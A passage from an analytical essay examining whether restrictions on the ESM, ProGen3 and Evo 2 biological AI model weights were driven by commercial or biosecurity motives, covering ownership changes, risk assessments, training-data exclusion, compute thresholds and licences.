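These figures are invented, but they show why a secretive drug developer's silence is almost worthless as evidence of motive. EvolutionaryScale's launch announcement is somewhat more informative. The company used it to promise openness about risk and to introduce both its open and its hosted models, so it could naturally have included a safety reason for withholding the larger ones. It gave none, which is modest evidence against the view that safety alone would have been enough reason to withhold them. But a launch announcement is also an advertisement, and a company may not want to tell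 customers that its main product is dangerous.

### Voluntary assessment and dangerous details

Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in the Science article *AI and biosecurity*, argue that voluntary assessment by developers is not enough and that governments need to act. They cite warnings from people who build the models, including Evo's creators, who wrote that a model able to judge which genetic sequences are fit could help find new treatments but also speed up the development of harmful synthetic microorganisms. Evo's creators acknowledged that serious barriers remained and called for discussion among scientists, security experts and policymakers.

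The ESM record partly supports the argument. A developer that assesses its own models chooses the tests, decides what counts as a bad result and controls how much others learn. EvolutionaryScale's framework left all three to the company. A voluntary system also doesn't cover developers who choose not to take part, and they may save time and money by skipping the work.

Outside expertise can improve a voluntary assessment without making it independent. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the Science article with Bloomfield, is also a co-author of Biohub's 2026 preprint. This suggests Biohub involved someone with a background in biosecurity policy, but as a co-author she was not an outside inspector, and the author list doesn't show what she contributed.

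Developers can reply that a thorough public assessment would itself be dangerous. A full report might show which toxins a model had redesigned successfully, which inputs had worked and which safeguards had failed. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* considers this defence for large language models, which power chatbots, and finds that developers often reveal very little about their methods and results. Epoch accepts that they may be trying to avoid spreading hazardous information, but doubts this is the full explanation.

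The defence may be stronger for biological design tools, because a protein-design test can produce a sequence that someone could try to make, whereas a chatbot test might produce an exam score. But publishing the date of a test, the names of the assessors or the general ability tested would seldom help an attacker.

A government agency or independent laboratory could examine a company's full results in confidence, so the risk of publishing details does not justify leaving assessment to the company. Bloomfield and colleagues can consistently hold that some findings should stay secret and that somebody outside the company must see them.

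A more serious problem with compulsory assessment is that there is no agreed method for it. The Center for Health Security notes that most existing methods are for large language models, that developers and evaluators have not agreed on best practices, and that very few methods for biological models are public. A government that required every developer to pass a test today might choose one that measures the wrong thing.

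Some researchers also doubt that the danger justifies heavy requirements. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concludes that the available scientific evidence does not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. It recommends analysing every step towards causing harm, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratories, instead of only what a model can do. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), argues that precautions should be proportionate because the tools could benefit vaccine development, agriculture and precision medicine.

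These objections apply more to a compulsory pass mark than to compulsory record-keeping. Rules could require developers to record what they tested, when, and with what result, even while experts disagree about the best test. Keeping these records would cost far less than delaying a release, and over time they would help researchers learn which tests are useful.

### What a checkable and safe record would contain

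SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, has shown that an assessor can publish much about its tests without publishing instructions for misuse. It reported that it examined unreleased versions of an OpenAI model from 2 to 9 April 2026, and that OpenAI had switched off its filtering of biological content for the tests. The model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's tests of expert knowledge. SecureBio described the results as less conclusive on two tests of practical computer work, one of which involved using biological AI tools to design proteins.

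The most sensitive material can go into a second version with fewer readers. Epoch AI already handles its data on biological models in this way. It publishes the database with the information about safeguards removed, and researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for the rest. A biotech company could divide a risk assessment along similar lines:

| Part of the record | Public version | Confidential version for outside reviewers |
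|---|---|---|
| Timing | Dates of the tests and of the release decision | Drafts and minutes from before the decision |
| Assessors | Names, employers and payment | Individual opinions, including disagreements |
| Model | Exact version, and whether any filters were active | Access to the model |
| Tests | The general ability tested and the type of test | Exact sequences, inputs and methods |
| Results | Performance relative to existing open models | Full scores and hazardous outputs |
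| Decision | The result that would have led to a different choice | Commercial arguments considered at the same time |

The last row matters most for judging motive. Suppose a company writes in January that it will withhold any model that beats the best open model by more than 10% at predicting how mutations affect certain dangerous viruses. In March, outside testers find that its small model is within the limit and its large one is far above it, so the company publishes only the small one. Outsiders can see that the rule would have called for releasing the large model too if it had scored within the limit. If a competitor later publishes an equally capable model and the company still withholds its own, outsiders can also see that the original safety reason no longer explains the restriction. The company may have found a new danger, but it would need to record that as well.

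A company can prove that a confidential assessment existed by a certain date by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The same file always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the report from the string or write a different report that matches it. If the company publishes the hash before announcing its decision, a reviewer who later receives the report can confirm that nobody has altered it since. The hash doesn't show that the report is honest. A company could also prepare two reports with opposite conclusions, publish both hashes and later reveal only the more convenient report, so reviewers should ask for every file whose hash the company published.

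An assessment also goes out of date, because the danger from a model depends partly on what people can combine it with. RAND, a US research organisation, tested whether seven leading language-model agents (AI systems that can operate other software) could choose suitable biological tools for a task. It then studied how the agents worked with two tools, ESM3 and EVEscape, the second of which predicts viral mutations that may evade immunity. Agents that can operate such tools might let less skilled people use them, a risk that tests of the protein model alone would miss. An assessment that supported release in 2024 may therefore need revision as agents improve, even though the protein model has not changed.

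## The ESM protein models under three owners, 2019 to 2026

Largely the same group of scientists has released ESM protein models under three owners: Meta, then the start-up EvolutionaryScale, and now the non-profit Biohub. Meta published its models openly. EvolutionaryScale offered its strongest models only through a hosted service, and Biohub has since openly released one of them, the 6-billion-parameter version of ESMC. This history suits the change test because the owner changed twice.

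The restriction on ESMC 6B was probably commercial, since it began under a commercial owner and ended under a charity. This timing doesn't show that all the restrictions were commercial, because other things changed along with the owner and the two larger ESM3 models are still closed.

### Meta, 2019 to 2023

Alexander Rives and his colleagues built ESM-1 at Meta's AI research unit in 2019. According to Amazon's launch press release (2024), it is widely recognised as the first large language model for proteins. Several versions followed, ending in 2022 with ESM-2, which has up to 15 billion parameters. Meta published the code and weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice.

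Other scientists used this freedom widely. In its ESM3 announcement, EvolutionaryScale listed groups that had used Meta's models to improve antibodies, predict the clinical effects of mutations and redesign proteins that switch off gene editors. Several had trained the models further on their own data, which requires the weights. One user was the drug company BioNTech. Meta sold advertising, so it lost little by letting a drug company use its models for free.

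This open period can't show what the scientists would have done with a stronger model such as ESM3. By the time they launched ESM3, they had also signed the responsible biodesign commitments and written a safety framework, so they may have become more worried about misuse since 2022.

### EvolutionaryScale, 2023 to 2025

The founding team left Meta in April 2023 and started EvolutionaryScale that July as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. On 25 June 2024 the company announced ESM3 and its first $142 million of funding.

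ESM3 came in a small, downloadable version and two larger ones, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale ran the two larger models on its own service, Forge, which began as a closed beta, a trial for selected users.

The company planned from the start to reach paying customers with the larger models. Amazon said the company's partnership with its cloud business, AWS, was meant to make the whole family easy to use for hundreds of thousands of researchers and nine of the ten largest drug companies. NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* promised the full family to "select customers" as a packaged service with enterprise support. Three days after the launch, AWS's *EvolutionaryScale’s ESM3, a frontier language model family for biology* (2024) announced that the small model was available and the others were "coming soon". EvolutionaryScale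 was also developing special versions of ESM3 for drug design.

Users can run a model through a cloud partner without receiving its weights, so these plans are compatible with a fear that releasing the weights could not be undone. They are harder to reconcile with a wish to keep the number of users small.

In January 2025, when Science published the ESM3 paper, EvolutionaryScale moved Forge into public beta and let scientists in universities and industry try some of the models free for a limited time. The company did not mention any new finding about risk. It may have widened access to attract future customers, or because it had watched users for seven months and seen nothing alarming. Hosted access became easier well before the owner changed, but the weights of the larger models stayed private.

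### Three arrangements for ESMC

EvolutionaryScale introduced a second family, ESM Cambrian, in December 2024. The company shortened the name to ESM C, which Biohub now writes as ESMC. ESM3 is mainly for generating proteins, while ESMC converts a protein's sequence into numbers that represent its biology. Scientists can feed these numbers into other programs, for example to predict how a mutation affects the protein.

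EvolutionaryScale set different terms for the three sizes of ESMC. Anyone, including a business, could download and use the 300-million-parameter version. Anyone could also download the 600-million version, but only for non-commercial use. EvolutionaryScale did not release the weights of the 6-billion version. Its *Cambrian Open License Agreement* covered the code for that model but listed no weights for it.

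The only ways to use ESMC 6B were to apply for access to Forge or, for companies, to use Amazon SageMaker, a service for running AI models on rented computers. In its README, EvolutionaryScale told SageMaker customers to pick a version, review the price and licence, and subscribe. A copy of the model then ran on a dedicated machine inside the customer's AWS account. EvolutionaryScale's *Cambrian Inference Clickthrough License Agreement* provides for "inference fees", charges for running the model.

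The README's instructions for SageMaker don't include an application or a statement of purpose. Amazon would have had the customers' billing details and may have made its own checks, so these buyers were not anonymous. But the documented route for paying customers involved less scrutiny by EvolutionaryScale than the route for scientists who applied to Forge, so the restriction looks commercial on the payment test.

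The ESM Cambrian announcement on EvolutionaryScale's old website doesn't show these arrangements. The page has been edited and now describes all three sizes as open and MIT-licensed, in wording that matches Biohub's later terms, so anyone relying on it would conclude that ESMC 6B had been open since 2024. Documents from the time give different terms. For example, in January 2025 EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esmc-600m-2024-12* still put the middle model under a "custom non-commercial license".

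### The move to Biohub

The team's move to Biohub became public in November 2025, and Rives became Biohub's head of science. In *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction* (2025), the company's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, described a transaction with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Biohub's founders, but gave no price or terms. The editor's introduction to *ESM*, Latent Space's podcast interview with Rives, calls the deal an acquisition.

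Biohub later changed the models' licences, so it must have obtained substantial rights to them. Outsiders can't tell whether the deal left it with obligations to EvolutionaryScale's investors, customers or cloud partners.

Biohub is a US charity, a 501(c)(3) organisation with no shareholders. It did not open everything at once. In March 2026, EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 announcement, by then on Biohub's website, still directed users to Forge and SageMaker for hosted access and listed only the 1.4-billion-parameter model as open.

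On 27 May 2026 Biohub released the weights of all three sizes of ESMC, and of its structure-prediction model ESMFold2, under the MIT licence, which Meta had also used. One of the downloads, *esmc-6b-2024-12*, has the same name as the gated model on Forge, and Biohub says it keeps this version for compatibility with older software. So Biohub seems to have released the same model that EvolutionaryScale withheld, rather than a weaker replacement. This makes the case useful for the change test, because the model's abilities stayed the same while its circumstances changed.

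| Model | Date | Owner | Form of access | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-1 to ESM-2 (up to 15 billion parameters) | 2019–2022 | Meta | Open weights | MIT |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion | June 2024 | EvolutionaryScale | Click-through download | Community License, then Cambrian Non-Commercial |
| ESM3, 7 and 98 billion | June 2024 | EvolutionaryScale | Hosted access, with a public beta of some models from January 2025 | Terms of the hosted service |
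| ESMC, 300 million | December 2024 | EvolutionaryScale | Open weights | Cambrian Open |
| ESMC, 600 million | December 2024 | EvolutionaryScale | Open weights, for non-commercial use | Cambrian Non-Commercial |
| ESMC, 6 billion | December 2024 | EvolutionaryScale | Hosted access through Forge or SageMaker | Forge terms, or Cambrian Inference Clickthrough |
| ESMC, all three sizes | May 2026 | Biohub | Open weights | MIT |
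| ESMFold2 | May 2026 | Biohub | Open weights | MIT |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion | May 2026 | Biohub | Click-through download | MIT, with the old non-commercial prompt still showing |
| ESM3, 7 and 98 billion | 2026 | Biohub | Hosted access | Terms of the hosted service |

### Which licence covers the small ESM3 model

The small ESM3 model appears to have two licences. EvolutionaryScale says on its website that the weights and code are available under the MIT licence. But on 28 May 2026, the day after Biohub's release, anyone downloading the model first had to accept the Cambrian Non-Commercial License Agreement. Lower on the download page, the EvolutionaryScale model card included the line "This repository is under a MIT license."

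The order of events probably explains the contradiction. In July 2024 the EvolutionaryScale README described the licence as non-commercial. That November, the company's *esm3-sm-open-v1* page still offered the model only under a Community License, and the *Community License Agreement* limited use to non-commercial organisations such as universities. The Cambrian Non-Commercial agreement then replaced that agreement. The company's 2024 documents are therefore consistent, and the earliest dated copies with the MIT wording are from May 2026, after the move to Biohub.

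The two texts can appear on one page because they come from different parts of the same file. Hugging Face, the hosting site, takes the click-through prompt from a settings block at the top and displays the rest as the model card. Someone apparently updated the card and forgot to update the prompt. A copy that another user uploaded later also has the MIT line.

Most likely, the small ESM3 model was limited to non-commercial use until 2026, and Biohub then meant to put it under the MIT licence. A drug company that plans to rely on this should still ask Biohub for written confirmation, because the terms users had to accept were the ones in the prompt.

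### Was the restriction on ESMC 6B commercial?

The release of ESMC 6B's weights fits a commercial explanation well. EvolutionaryScale needed income and could sell access to the model. Biohub had philanthropic money and a stated commitment to open science, so it gained little by keeping the weights private. It released them less than seven months after EvolutionaryScale's team arrived.

EvolutionaryScale had already let people download the 600-million-parameter ESMC model, so the model's non-commercial licence offered almost no protection against misuse. The licence served the company's business, and Biohub dropped it on the same day it opened the 6-billion-parameter version. The reason for restricting the larger model was ambiguous, but since Biohub lifted both restrictions together, the simplest explanation is that both were commercial.

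The scientists had also stayed largely the same. Biohub's 2026 preprint shares 15 of the ESM3 paper's 25 authors, including Rives. Biohub added a safety team, but the move to open release did not come from replacing cautious model builders with careless ones.

Several other explanations deserve weight, because the owner, the market and the knowledge of risk all changed between December 2024 and May 2026.

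Nearly 18 months had passed since EvolutionaryScale introduced ESMC 6B. AI models lose commercial value quickly, and the company might have opened this one itself by 2026. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the larger ESM3 models are older and remain gated.

**Competitors had caught up.** Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* compares ESMFold2 with Chai-1, Boltz-1 and AlphaFold 3. Strong rivals weaken both the commercial and the safety reasons for restricting a model, so their arrival doesn't show which reason mattered more. These rivals also predict protein structures, as ESMFold2 does but ESMC does not. A closer comparison for ESMC is ESM-2, which Meta had already published in 2022. EvolutionaryScale said in its README that the 6-billion-parameter ESMC outperformed the best ESM-2 models by a wide margin, so releasing its weights in 2024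 would have improved on what was openly available. Whether the same was true in 2026 depends on what other developers had released by then.

**The most serious alternative explanation is that Biohub had assessed the risk.** Biohub says its risk assessments informed the release, and a developer that had withheld a model for safety would be right to open it once good tests were reassuring. If so, EvolutionaryScale was waiting for evidence that Biohub later obtained. The paid SageMaker route doesn't rule this out, since a company might accept the risk of hosted use but not that of publishing the weights. But if EvolutionaryScale was waiting for an assessment, it had good reason to say so. It told users how to apply for the 6-billion-parameter model and how to pay for it, but the responsible development section of its README described precautions only for the small ESM3.

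**Biohub needed to publish ESMC 6B for other reasons.** ESMFold2 takes its input from ESMC 6B. Biohub's *ESMC-6B-hf* explains that ESMFold2 was trained on top of a "frozen" copy of the language model, one whose weights stay fixed. Anyone who wants to run ESMFold2 on their own computer therefore needs the ESMC 6B weights too, so Biohub could hardly withhold them once it had decided to publish ESMFold2. This explanation concerns Biohub's reasons for opening the model and gives little insight into EvolutionaryScale's reasons for closing it.

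Biohub's philanthropic funding also complicates the comparison. It removed the need to sell access, which is the change the commercial explanation relies on, but Biohub has its own reasons to publish. It presents free access as part of its mission to cure and prevent disease, and a charity can cite widely used models as evidence that it spends its money well. The ESM team therefore moved between owners with opposite incentives, and Biohub might have released a model that a neutral owner with the same safety concerns would have withheld.

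How far the opening should change someone's mind depends mostly on the risk assessment. Take an observer who starts with a 50% chance that EvolutionaryScale's safety reason alone would have been enough to withhold the weights. Suppose that without a sufficient safety reason, a charity taking over the model would open it within seven months 80% of the time. If the observer thinks a model withheld for safety would have passed a new assessment and come out just as quickly only 20% of the time, the probability falls to

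0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%

If the observer thinks this would have happened 60% of the time, the result is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8) = 43%

These percentages are invented, to illustrate that the release of ESMC 6B is strong evidence only for someone who doubts that an honest assessment would have cleared the model. Someone who always thought it harmless will expect it to pass, and so should learn less from its release.

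Even if the danger and everyone's view of it had stayed the same, a charity's decision to release would mean only that the safety reason was not enough alone. Safety could still have played a part, since the company might have needed both safety and business reasons to restrict a model. This seems less likely for EvolutionaryScale. The company restricted commercial use of ESMC 600M, where safety could hardly have been the reason, so it was evidently willing to restrict a model for business reasons alone.

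The evidence suggests that ESMC 6B was restricted mainly for commercial reasons. The change of owner is only part of that evidence. The paid click-through route and the non-commercial limit on the smaller model also support this explanation, and both were in place before Biohub took over.

### The ESM3 models that remain gated

Biohub left ESM3 out of its May 2026 release and its list of assessed components. Its software documentation still refers ESM3 users to a separate README. A Kortix setup guide for a version of the software issued after the May release lists the small ESM3 model as the one to run locally and the medium and large models, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, as hosted. Users of the two larger models must therefore still send their queries to computers run by someone else.

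Biohub, as a charity, has less reason than a start-up to withhold a model for profit. Its continued restriction of ESM3 would therefore be good evidence of a safety motive if it had examined the model and reported that it was more dangerous than ESMC. Biohub has not published such a finding, and there are more ordinary explanations for the restriction.

Biohub may simply not have got round to publishing ESM3. The model dates from 2024, Biohub's scientists have moved on to newer ones, and a proper release takes work on code, documentation and testing. ESMFold2 doesn't depend on ESM3, so Biohub had no technical need to publish it. EvolutionaryScale may also have signed agreements with customers or cloud companies that still limit what Biohub can do. Outsiders can't check this because the terms of the 2025 transaction are private.

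Size might explain the restriction on the largest model but not the one on the middle model. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the 98-billion-parameter model's weights need about 196 gigabytes, more than most single graphics processors can hold. Few laboratories could run it easily, so publishing it would help fewer people. The 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card, and it is only slightly larger than ESMC 6B.

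An ESM3 model and an ESMC model of almost the same size, made by largely the same team, now belong to the same charity, yet the ESM3 model is restricted and the ESMC model is open. A safety reason for this difference would have to depend on what the models do. ESM3 generates proteins directly, while ESMC mainly represents them, and generation might reasonably be considered more dangerous. But Biohub also released a system for designing proteins that bind to chosen targets, so it can't regard protein design in general as too dangerous to publish.

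The training data offer a more specific safety reason. EvolutionaryScale removed viral proteins from the data for the small ESM3 model, and the company's model card describes this precaution for that model only. If the 7- and 98-billion-parameter versions did learn from viral proteins, publishing them would release knowledge that the team deliberately kept out of the open version. That would justify restricting access to both, whatever their size, and would explain why only the small model is open.

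Biohub could test this explanation by running the evaluations it used for ESMC 6B on the 7-billion-parameter ESM3 model. If they showed that ESM3 was riskier, Biohub would have a documented safety reason for restricting access. If ESM3 was no riskier and Biohub still withheld it, the reason would more likely be a contract or neglect.

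## Opening small models and gating large ones

EvolutionaryScale released the smaller versions of both its model families, ESM3 at 1.4 billion parameters and ESMC at 300 million and 600 million, and withheld the larger ones. A company could do this for commercial or safety reasons, but size is a sensible safety cutoff only if larger models are more dangerous.

Profluent divided its ProGen3 family in a similar way. *Introducing ProGen3* (2025) compared versions with 339 million, 3 billion and 46 billion parameters. Profluent describes its code page as a public release of the family, and it has published weights for at least a 1-billion-parameter version, for non-commercial use. Its announcement offered no download of the 46-billion-parameter model. Instead, Profluent promised the models to "select partners" through an exclusive early access programme, and said some partners might be able to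 adapt its best models to their own data. The company gave no safety reason for this. It presented the programme and the licensing of its proteins as two ways to do business with it.

### What larger protein models do better

The clearest gains from size in ESM3 are on a task that EvolutionaryScale calls atomic coordination. Many proteins work by holding another molecule in a pocket, and the amino acids that line the pocket may be far apart along the chain. In a test described in Hayes (2025), *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, researchers gave ESM3 the positions of these amino acids in binding sites from 46 known proteins and had it build a new protein around each site. A model solved a site if at least one of 128 attempts passed two computational checks. The key amino acids had to be within about 1.5 ångströms (0.15 nanometres) of their intended positions,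 and structure-prediction software had to be confident in the overall shape.

The table gives the results after the researchers trained each model further on examples of good designs. It also gives a simpler measure, contact accuracy, which is how often a model's most confident guesses about which amino acids touch each other were right. Tokens are the small units of data that a model reads in training.

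| ESM3 version | Training tokens | Contact accuracy | Binding sites solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 75 billion | 0.76 | 14.2% |
| 7 billion | 560 billion | 0.82 | 33.7% |
| 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.85 | 44.6% |

Larger models did better on both measures, and a different kind of tuning, which used pairs of good and bad designs, raised the binding-site scores much further. But moving from 7 to 98 billion parameters took about 45 times as much computing and brought about half the improvement of the previous increase in size.

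According to Hayes, EvolutionaryScale designed all the candidate fluorescent proteins for its best-known result with its middle model, which has 7 billion parameters, without special tuning. A company that wanted to withhold its commercially useful models would therefore have had reason to restrict models of that size and larger.

Profluent's experiments also show real but uneven gains from larger models. Its team generated proteins with each model and counted how many were clearly different from one another. The 46-billion-parameter model produced 59% more distinct proteins than the 3-billion model and 198% more than the 339-million one. The ninefold increase in size from the smallest model to the middle one therefore added about 87%, more than the fifteenfold increase to the largest. Size made less difference to whether cells could make the proteins. In the laboratory, cells typically produced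 designs from every model about as well as natural proteins of the same family.

The largest ProGen3 model gained most from laboratory data. After Profluent tuned it on measurements of real proteins, the correlation between its predictions and the proteins' measured quality rose from 33.1% to 67.3%. A drug company with its own measurements would probably pay for that. But Profluent and EvolutionaryScale both had a commercial interest in showing that larger models are worth having, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without the weights. The ProGen3 paper, *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, notes in its abstract that there has been little systematic study of how size affects the proteins a model generates.

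Parameter counts are a poor guide to capability when models come from different families. EvolutionaryScale says that the 600-million-parameter ESMC rivals the 3-billion version of the older ESM-2 and approaches the 15-billion one. A rule allowing the release of any model below a billion parameters would have permitted ESMC but blocked the 3-billion ESM-2, which was no better. Such a rule would also permit more capable models each year, as developers learned to get more from each parameter.

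Better data explain part of the improvement. For ESMC, the developers enlarged the training set from about 50 million sequences to about 2.8 billion, many of them from microbes in soil, the ocean and animal guts. Biohub then found that performance improved steadily up to 6 billion parameters, whereas ESM-2 had improved less and less as it grew. Epoch AI similarly concludes that, across the field, the availability and quality of data seem to limit progress more than computing power does, and that computing power may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse.

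### Useful abilities and dangerous ones

None of these tests measured a dangerous ability. Building proteins around binding sites can help with both medicines and toxins, but the scores don't show how much more the 98-billion-parameter model would help a malicious user cause harm than the 7-billion-parameter one. That also depends on how much of the training data covers toxins and viruses. A large model trained only on plant enzymes would be less worrying than a small one trained on viruses that infect people.

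Small specialised tools may also be better than large models at the tasks that cause concern. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) cites recent results in which purpose-built tools outperformed large biological models on many tasks involving viruses. A policy based on size would not restrict these tools.

Model size has some practical advantages as a dividing line. A developer knows it before training starts, nobody can argue about it afterwards, and within one family trained on the same data, the larger model is normally more capable. Experts have not agreed on how to test biological models for danger, so a cautious developer might reasonably use size as a stand-in until they do.

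Another possibility is that EvolutionaryScale drew its line at what scientists could already download. The standard 1.4-billion ESM3 scored 0.76 for contact accuracy, against 0.75 for the 3-billion version of ESM-2, which Meta had published in 2022. The 600-million ESMC was also close to models that Meta had already released. The company withheld the versions that were clearly better. (The comparison is rougher for ESM3, because users can give it instructions about a protein's structure and function, which ESM-2 was not built to follow.)

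This explanation fits the evidence better than a fixed parameter cutoff does, but it doesn't show whether the motive is commercial or safety-related. A model that only matches free ones adds little danger and is hard to sell, so either motive would lead the company to start withholding models once its own outperformed the free ones.

### The data missing from the open ESM3

The open version of ESM3 differs from the gated ones in training as well as size. EvolutionaryScale trained it separately, on 300 billion tokens instead of the 75 billion used for the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model. Before this run, the developers removed data on viruses and on pathogens and toxins from a US government list.

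Besides excluding data to limit what ESM3 learned, EvolutionaryScale restricted what users could ask of the open version and read from it. ESM3 can take keywords that describe what a protein should do, and its function decoder turns the model's predictions about function back into words. EvolutionaryScale filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the decoder in the open version. According to a passage of the ESM3 paper quoted by Black and colleagues, the developers also removed the model's ability to follow prompts related to viruses and toxins.

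It isn't clear how much data EvolutionaryScale removed from the open model's training set. The model's download page lists 2.78 billion natural proteins and 771 billion tokens, the same totals the company gives for the ESM3 family as a whole, so someone probably copied them without subtracting the excluded sequences.

The gated models were almost certainly trained on viral proteins. Hayes says the team downloaded several large public protein databases and trained the largest model on all of the resulting data. He mentions removing proteins set aside for testing, but not viral proteins or toxins. The team would also have had no need to remove these from the open model's data if it had already removed them from the data for every model.

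This supports a safety reason for withholding the weights of the larger models, which encoded information missing from the small one. Withholding them also had a commercial benefit, because people who design vaccines and antiviral antibodies want a model that works well on viruses, and they could get the unfiltered one only from EvolutionaryScale.

The same reason doesn't seem to apply to ESMC. Biohub lists three public sources of training data for the whole family and doesn't mention removing viral sequences. If the developers removed none, the 600-million-parameter model that EvolutionaryScale opened in 2024 and the 6-billion-parameter model it withheld were trained on the same kinds of protein, and the difference between them would have been how well they had learned.

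Data exclusion is also a weaker safeguard for an open model than for a hosted one because people who have the weights can recover the abilities it removed, as Epoch AI notes.

### Evo 2, a large model with open weights

The non-profit Arc Institute published all three sizes of its DNA model, Evo 2, with 1 billion, 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The largest has more than six times as many parameters as the ESMC model that EvolutionaryScale withheld. Arc restricted the training data instead of the model size, leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. In a passage quoted by Black and colleagues, Arc's scientists explained that they did not want an openly shared model to spread the ability "to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

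Arc did not plan to sell access to Evo 2, so it had little commercial reason to remove the data, and its stated reason is easy to believe. Its decision also shows that scientists who took misuse seriously were willing to publish a model with 40 billion parameters. They were concerned about what the model had learned rather than its size, and they applied the restriction to their best model as well as the small ones.

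Evo 2 is an imperfect comparison because it works with DNA, while ESM3 works with proteins, and the same number of parameters may mean something different in each. Arc's scientists could also have been too optimistic about data exclusion. Black and colleagues mention a concern that highly capable models might infer dangerous information from the remaining data. If so, exclusion would become less reliable as models improved, and a developer would have a safety reason to withhold a large model even after removing hazardous data from its training set. EvolutionaryScale could have held that view, but did not give it as a reason when it launched ESM3.

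### The federal reporting threshold

The line between open and gated models might also have come from the US government. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to report to the government on certain powerful models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ computing operations in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it was in force when EvolutionaryScale introduced ESM3 and ESMC.

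Biohub has published training figures for the three ESMC models. For ESM3, a common rule of thumb gives a good estimate of training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model, this gives 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the 6.72 × 10²⁰ that Hayes reports. For the largest model, it gives 1.06 × 10²⁴, consistent with the company's figure of "over" 10²⁴.

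| Model | Training operations | Above 10²³? | Weights at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 1.4 billion (open version) | about 2.5 × 10²¹ (estimate) | No | Downloadable |
| ESM3, 7 billion | about 2.4 × 10²² (estimate) | No | Withheld |
| ESM3, 98 billion | over 10²⁴ | Yes | Withheld |
| ESMC, 300 million | 1.26 × 10²² | No | Downloadable |
| ESMC, 600 million | 2.17 × 10²² | No | Downloadable |
| ESMC, 6 billion | 2.37 × 10²³ | Yes | Withheld |

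The threshold fits ESMC, since EvolutionaryScale released the two models below it and withheld the one above. But the 6-billion-parameter model took about eleven times as much computing as the 600-million-parameter one, and any threshold between them would have fit equally well.

EvolutionaryScale withheld the 7-billion-parameter version of ESM3 even though it was at only about a quarter of the government's computing threshold. Six months later, anyone could download the 600-million-parameter ESMC, which had taken almost the same amount of computing. So the company can't have been following a simple computing threshold, whether the government's or a stricter one of its own, unless it changed the threshold between the two launches.

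The order also gave companies no obvious reason to restrict release. Those above the threshold could still publish their weights, and they had to report whether or not they did. At most, the threshold might have influenced EvolutionaryScale as a sign of what the government considered risky, or made its lawyers more cautious about large releases. That caution should have eased after January 2025, but the company still did not open the 6-billion-parameter ESMC, and another 16 months passed before Biohub did.

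ProGen3 and Evo 2 add little here because both came after the order was revoked. Arc released Evo 2 in February 2025, and Profluent announced ProGen3 three months after the revocation. ProGen3's training compute is also uncertain. Profluent trained its largest model on 1.5 trillion tokens, for which the rule of thumb gives about 4 × 10²³ operations. But ProGen3 is sparse, meaning only some of its parameters are active at a time. Profluent says this made it four times faster, so the true figure could be as low as 10²³, right at the threshold.

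### What was restricted, and what it cost

EvolutionaryScale's two restrictions on ESM3 differ in what they cover. The data exclusion covered viruses, toxins and related keywords, which is where a safety team would start. The size limit covered everything the larger models could do, including designing fluorescent proteins and enzymes that break down plastic. Such a broad limit makes sense if a developer can't separate harmless uses from dangerous ones, but EvolutionaryScale had a partial method for doing so and considered it good enough for the small model.

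The company could have used the same method on the 7-billion-parameter model and published a filtered version. Epoch AI estimates that a run the size of the largest ESM3 would cost in the high millions of dollars. If cost rises in proportion to computing, repeating the 7-billion run would have cost something like $200,000, a small sum for a company that had just raised $142 million. Repeating the 98-billion run would have cost millions again, which would explain why nobody made a filtered version of that model.

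The team may have had safety reasons not to publish a filtered 7-billion-parameter model, either because it doubted that excluding data would still work in a much more capable model or because it had no time to test this. But the company also had a commercial reason, since a free model that could do most of what it had demonstrated at its launch would have competed with the service it hoped to sell.

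Judged by what the companies gave up, the data exclusion is modest evidence of real concern about misuse. EvolutionaryScale paid for an extra training run, probably a few tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and accepted lower scores on virus benchmarks. But the filtered model earned no fees, and the company kept the unfiltered versions for its hosted service. Arc gave up more because it accepted the same kind of weakness in its best model. By limiting the size of the ESM3 model it opened, EvolutionaryScale gave up some free publicity and outside research on its larger models, but it also protected its main source of future income.

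Profluent's restriction looks commercial on both tests. The company reserved its strongest models for partners, named no hazardous use that the restriction was meant to prevent, and stood to earn money from it. But Profluent wrote the announcement to attract customers, so the lack of any mention of misuse is weak evidence that the restriction was commercial. There would be reason to reconsider if the company said it had also kept dangerous sequences out of the 46-billion-parameter model, or had turned a partner away because of what the partner wanted to design.

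## What the licences forbid

A licence that sets out what people may do with a model has legal force, whereas nobody could hold Profluent to what it left out of its ProGen3 announcement. A company will struggle to sue someone for doing what its own licence allows. The bans are also useful evidence of what a company wanted the power to stop, because it pays lawyers to write them and can go to court over them.

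A licence shows what the company wanted when it wrote the terms, but it binds the company less firmly if the company can change it. InstaDeep's *Open Model Licence* grants users "irrevocable" non-commercial rights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, grant "revocable" rights. EvolutionaryScale kept the right to amend its first licence and promised only "reasonable efforts" to warn users of harmful changes.

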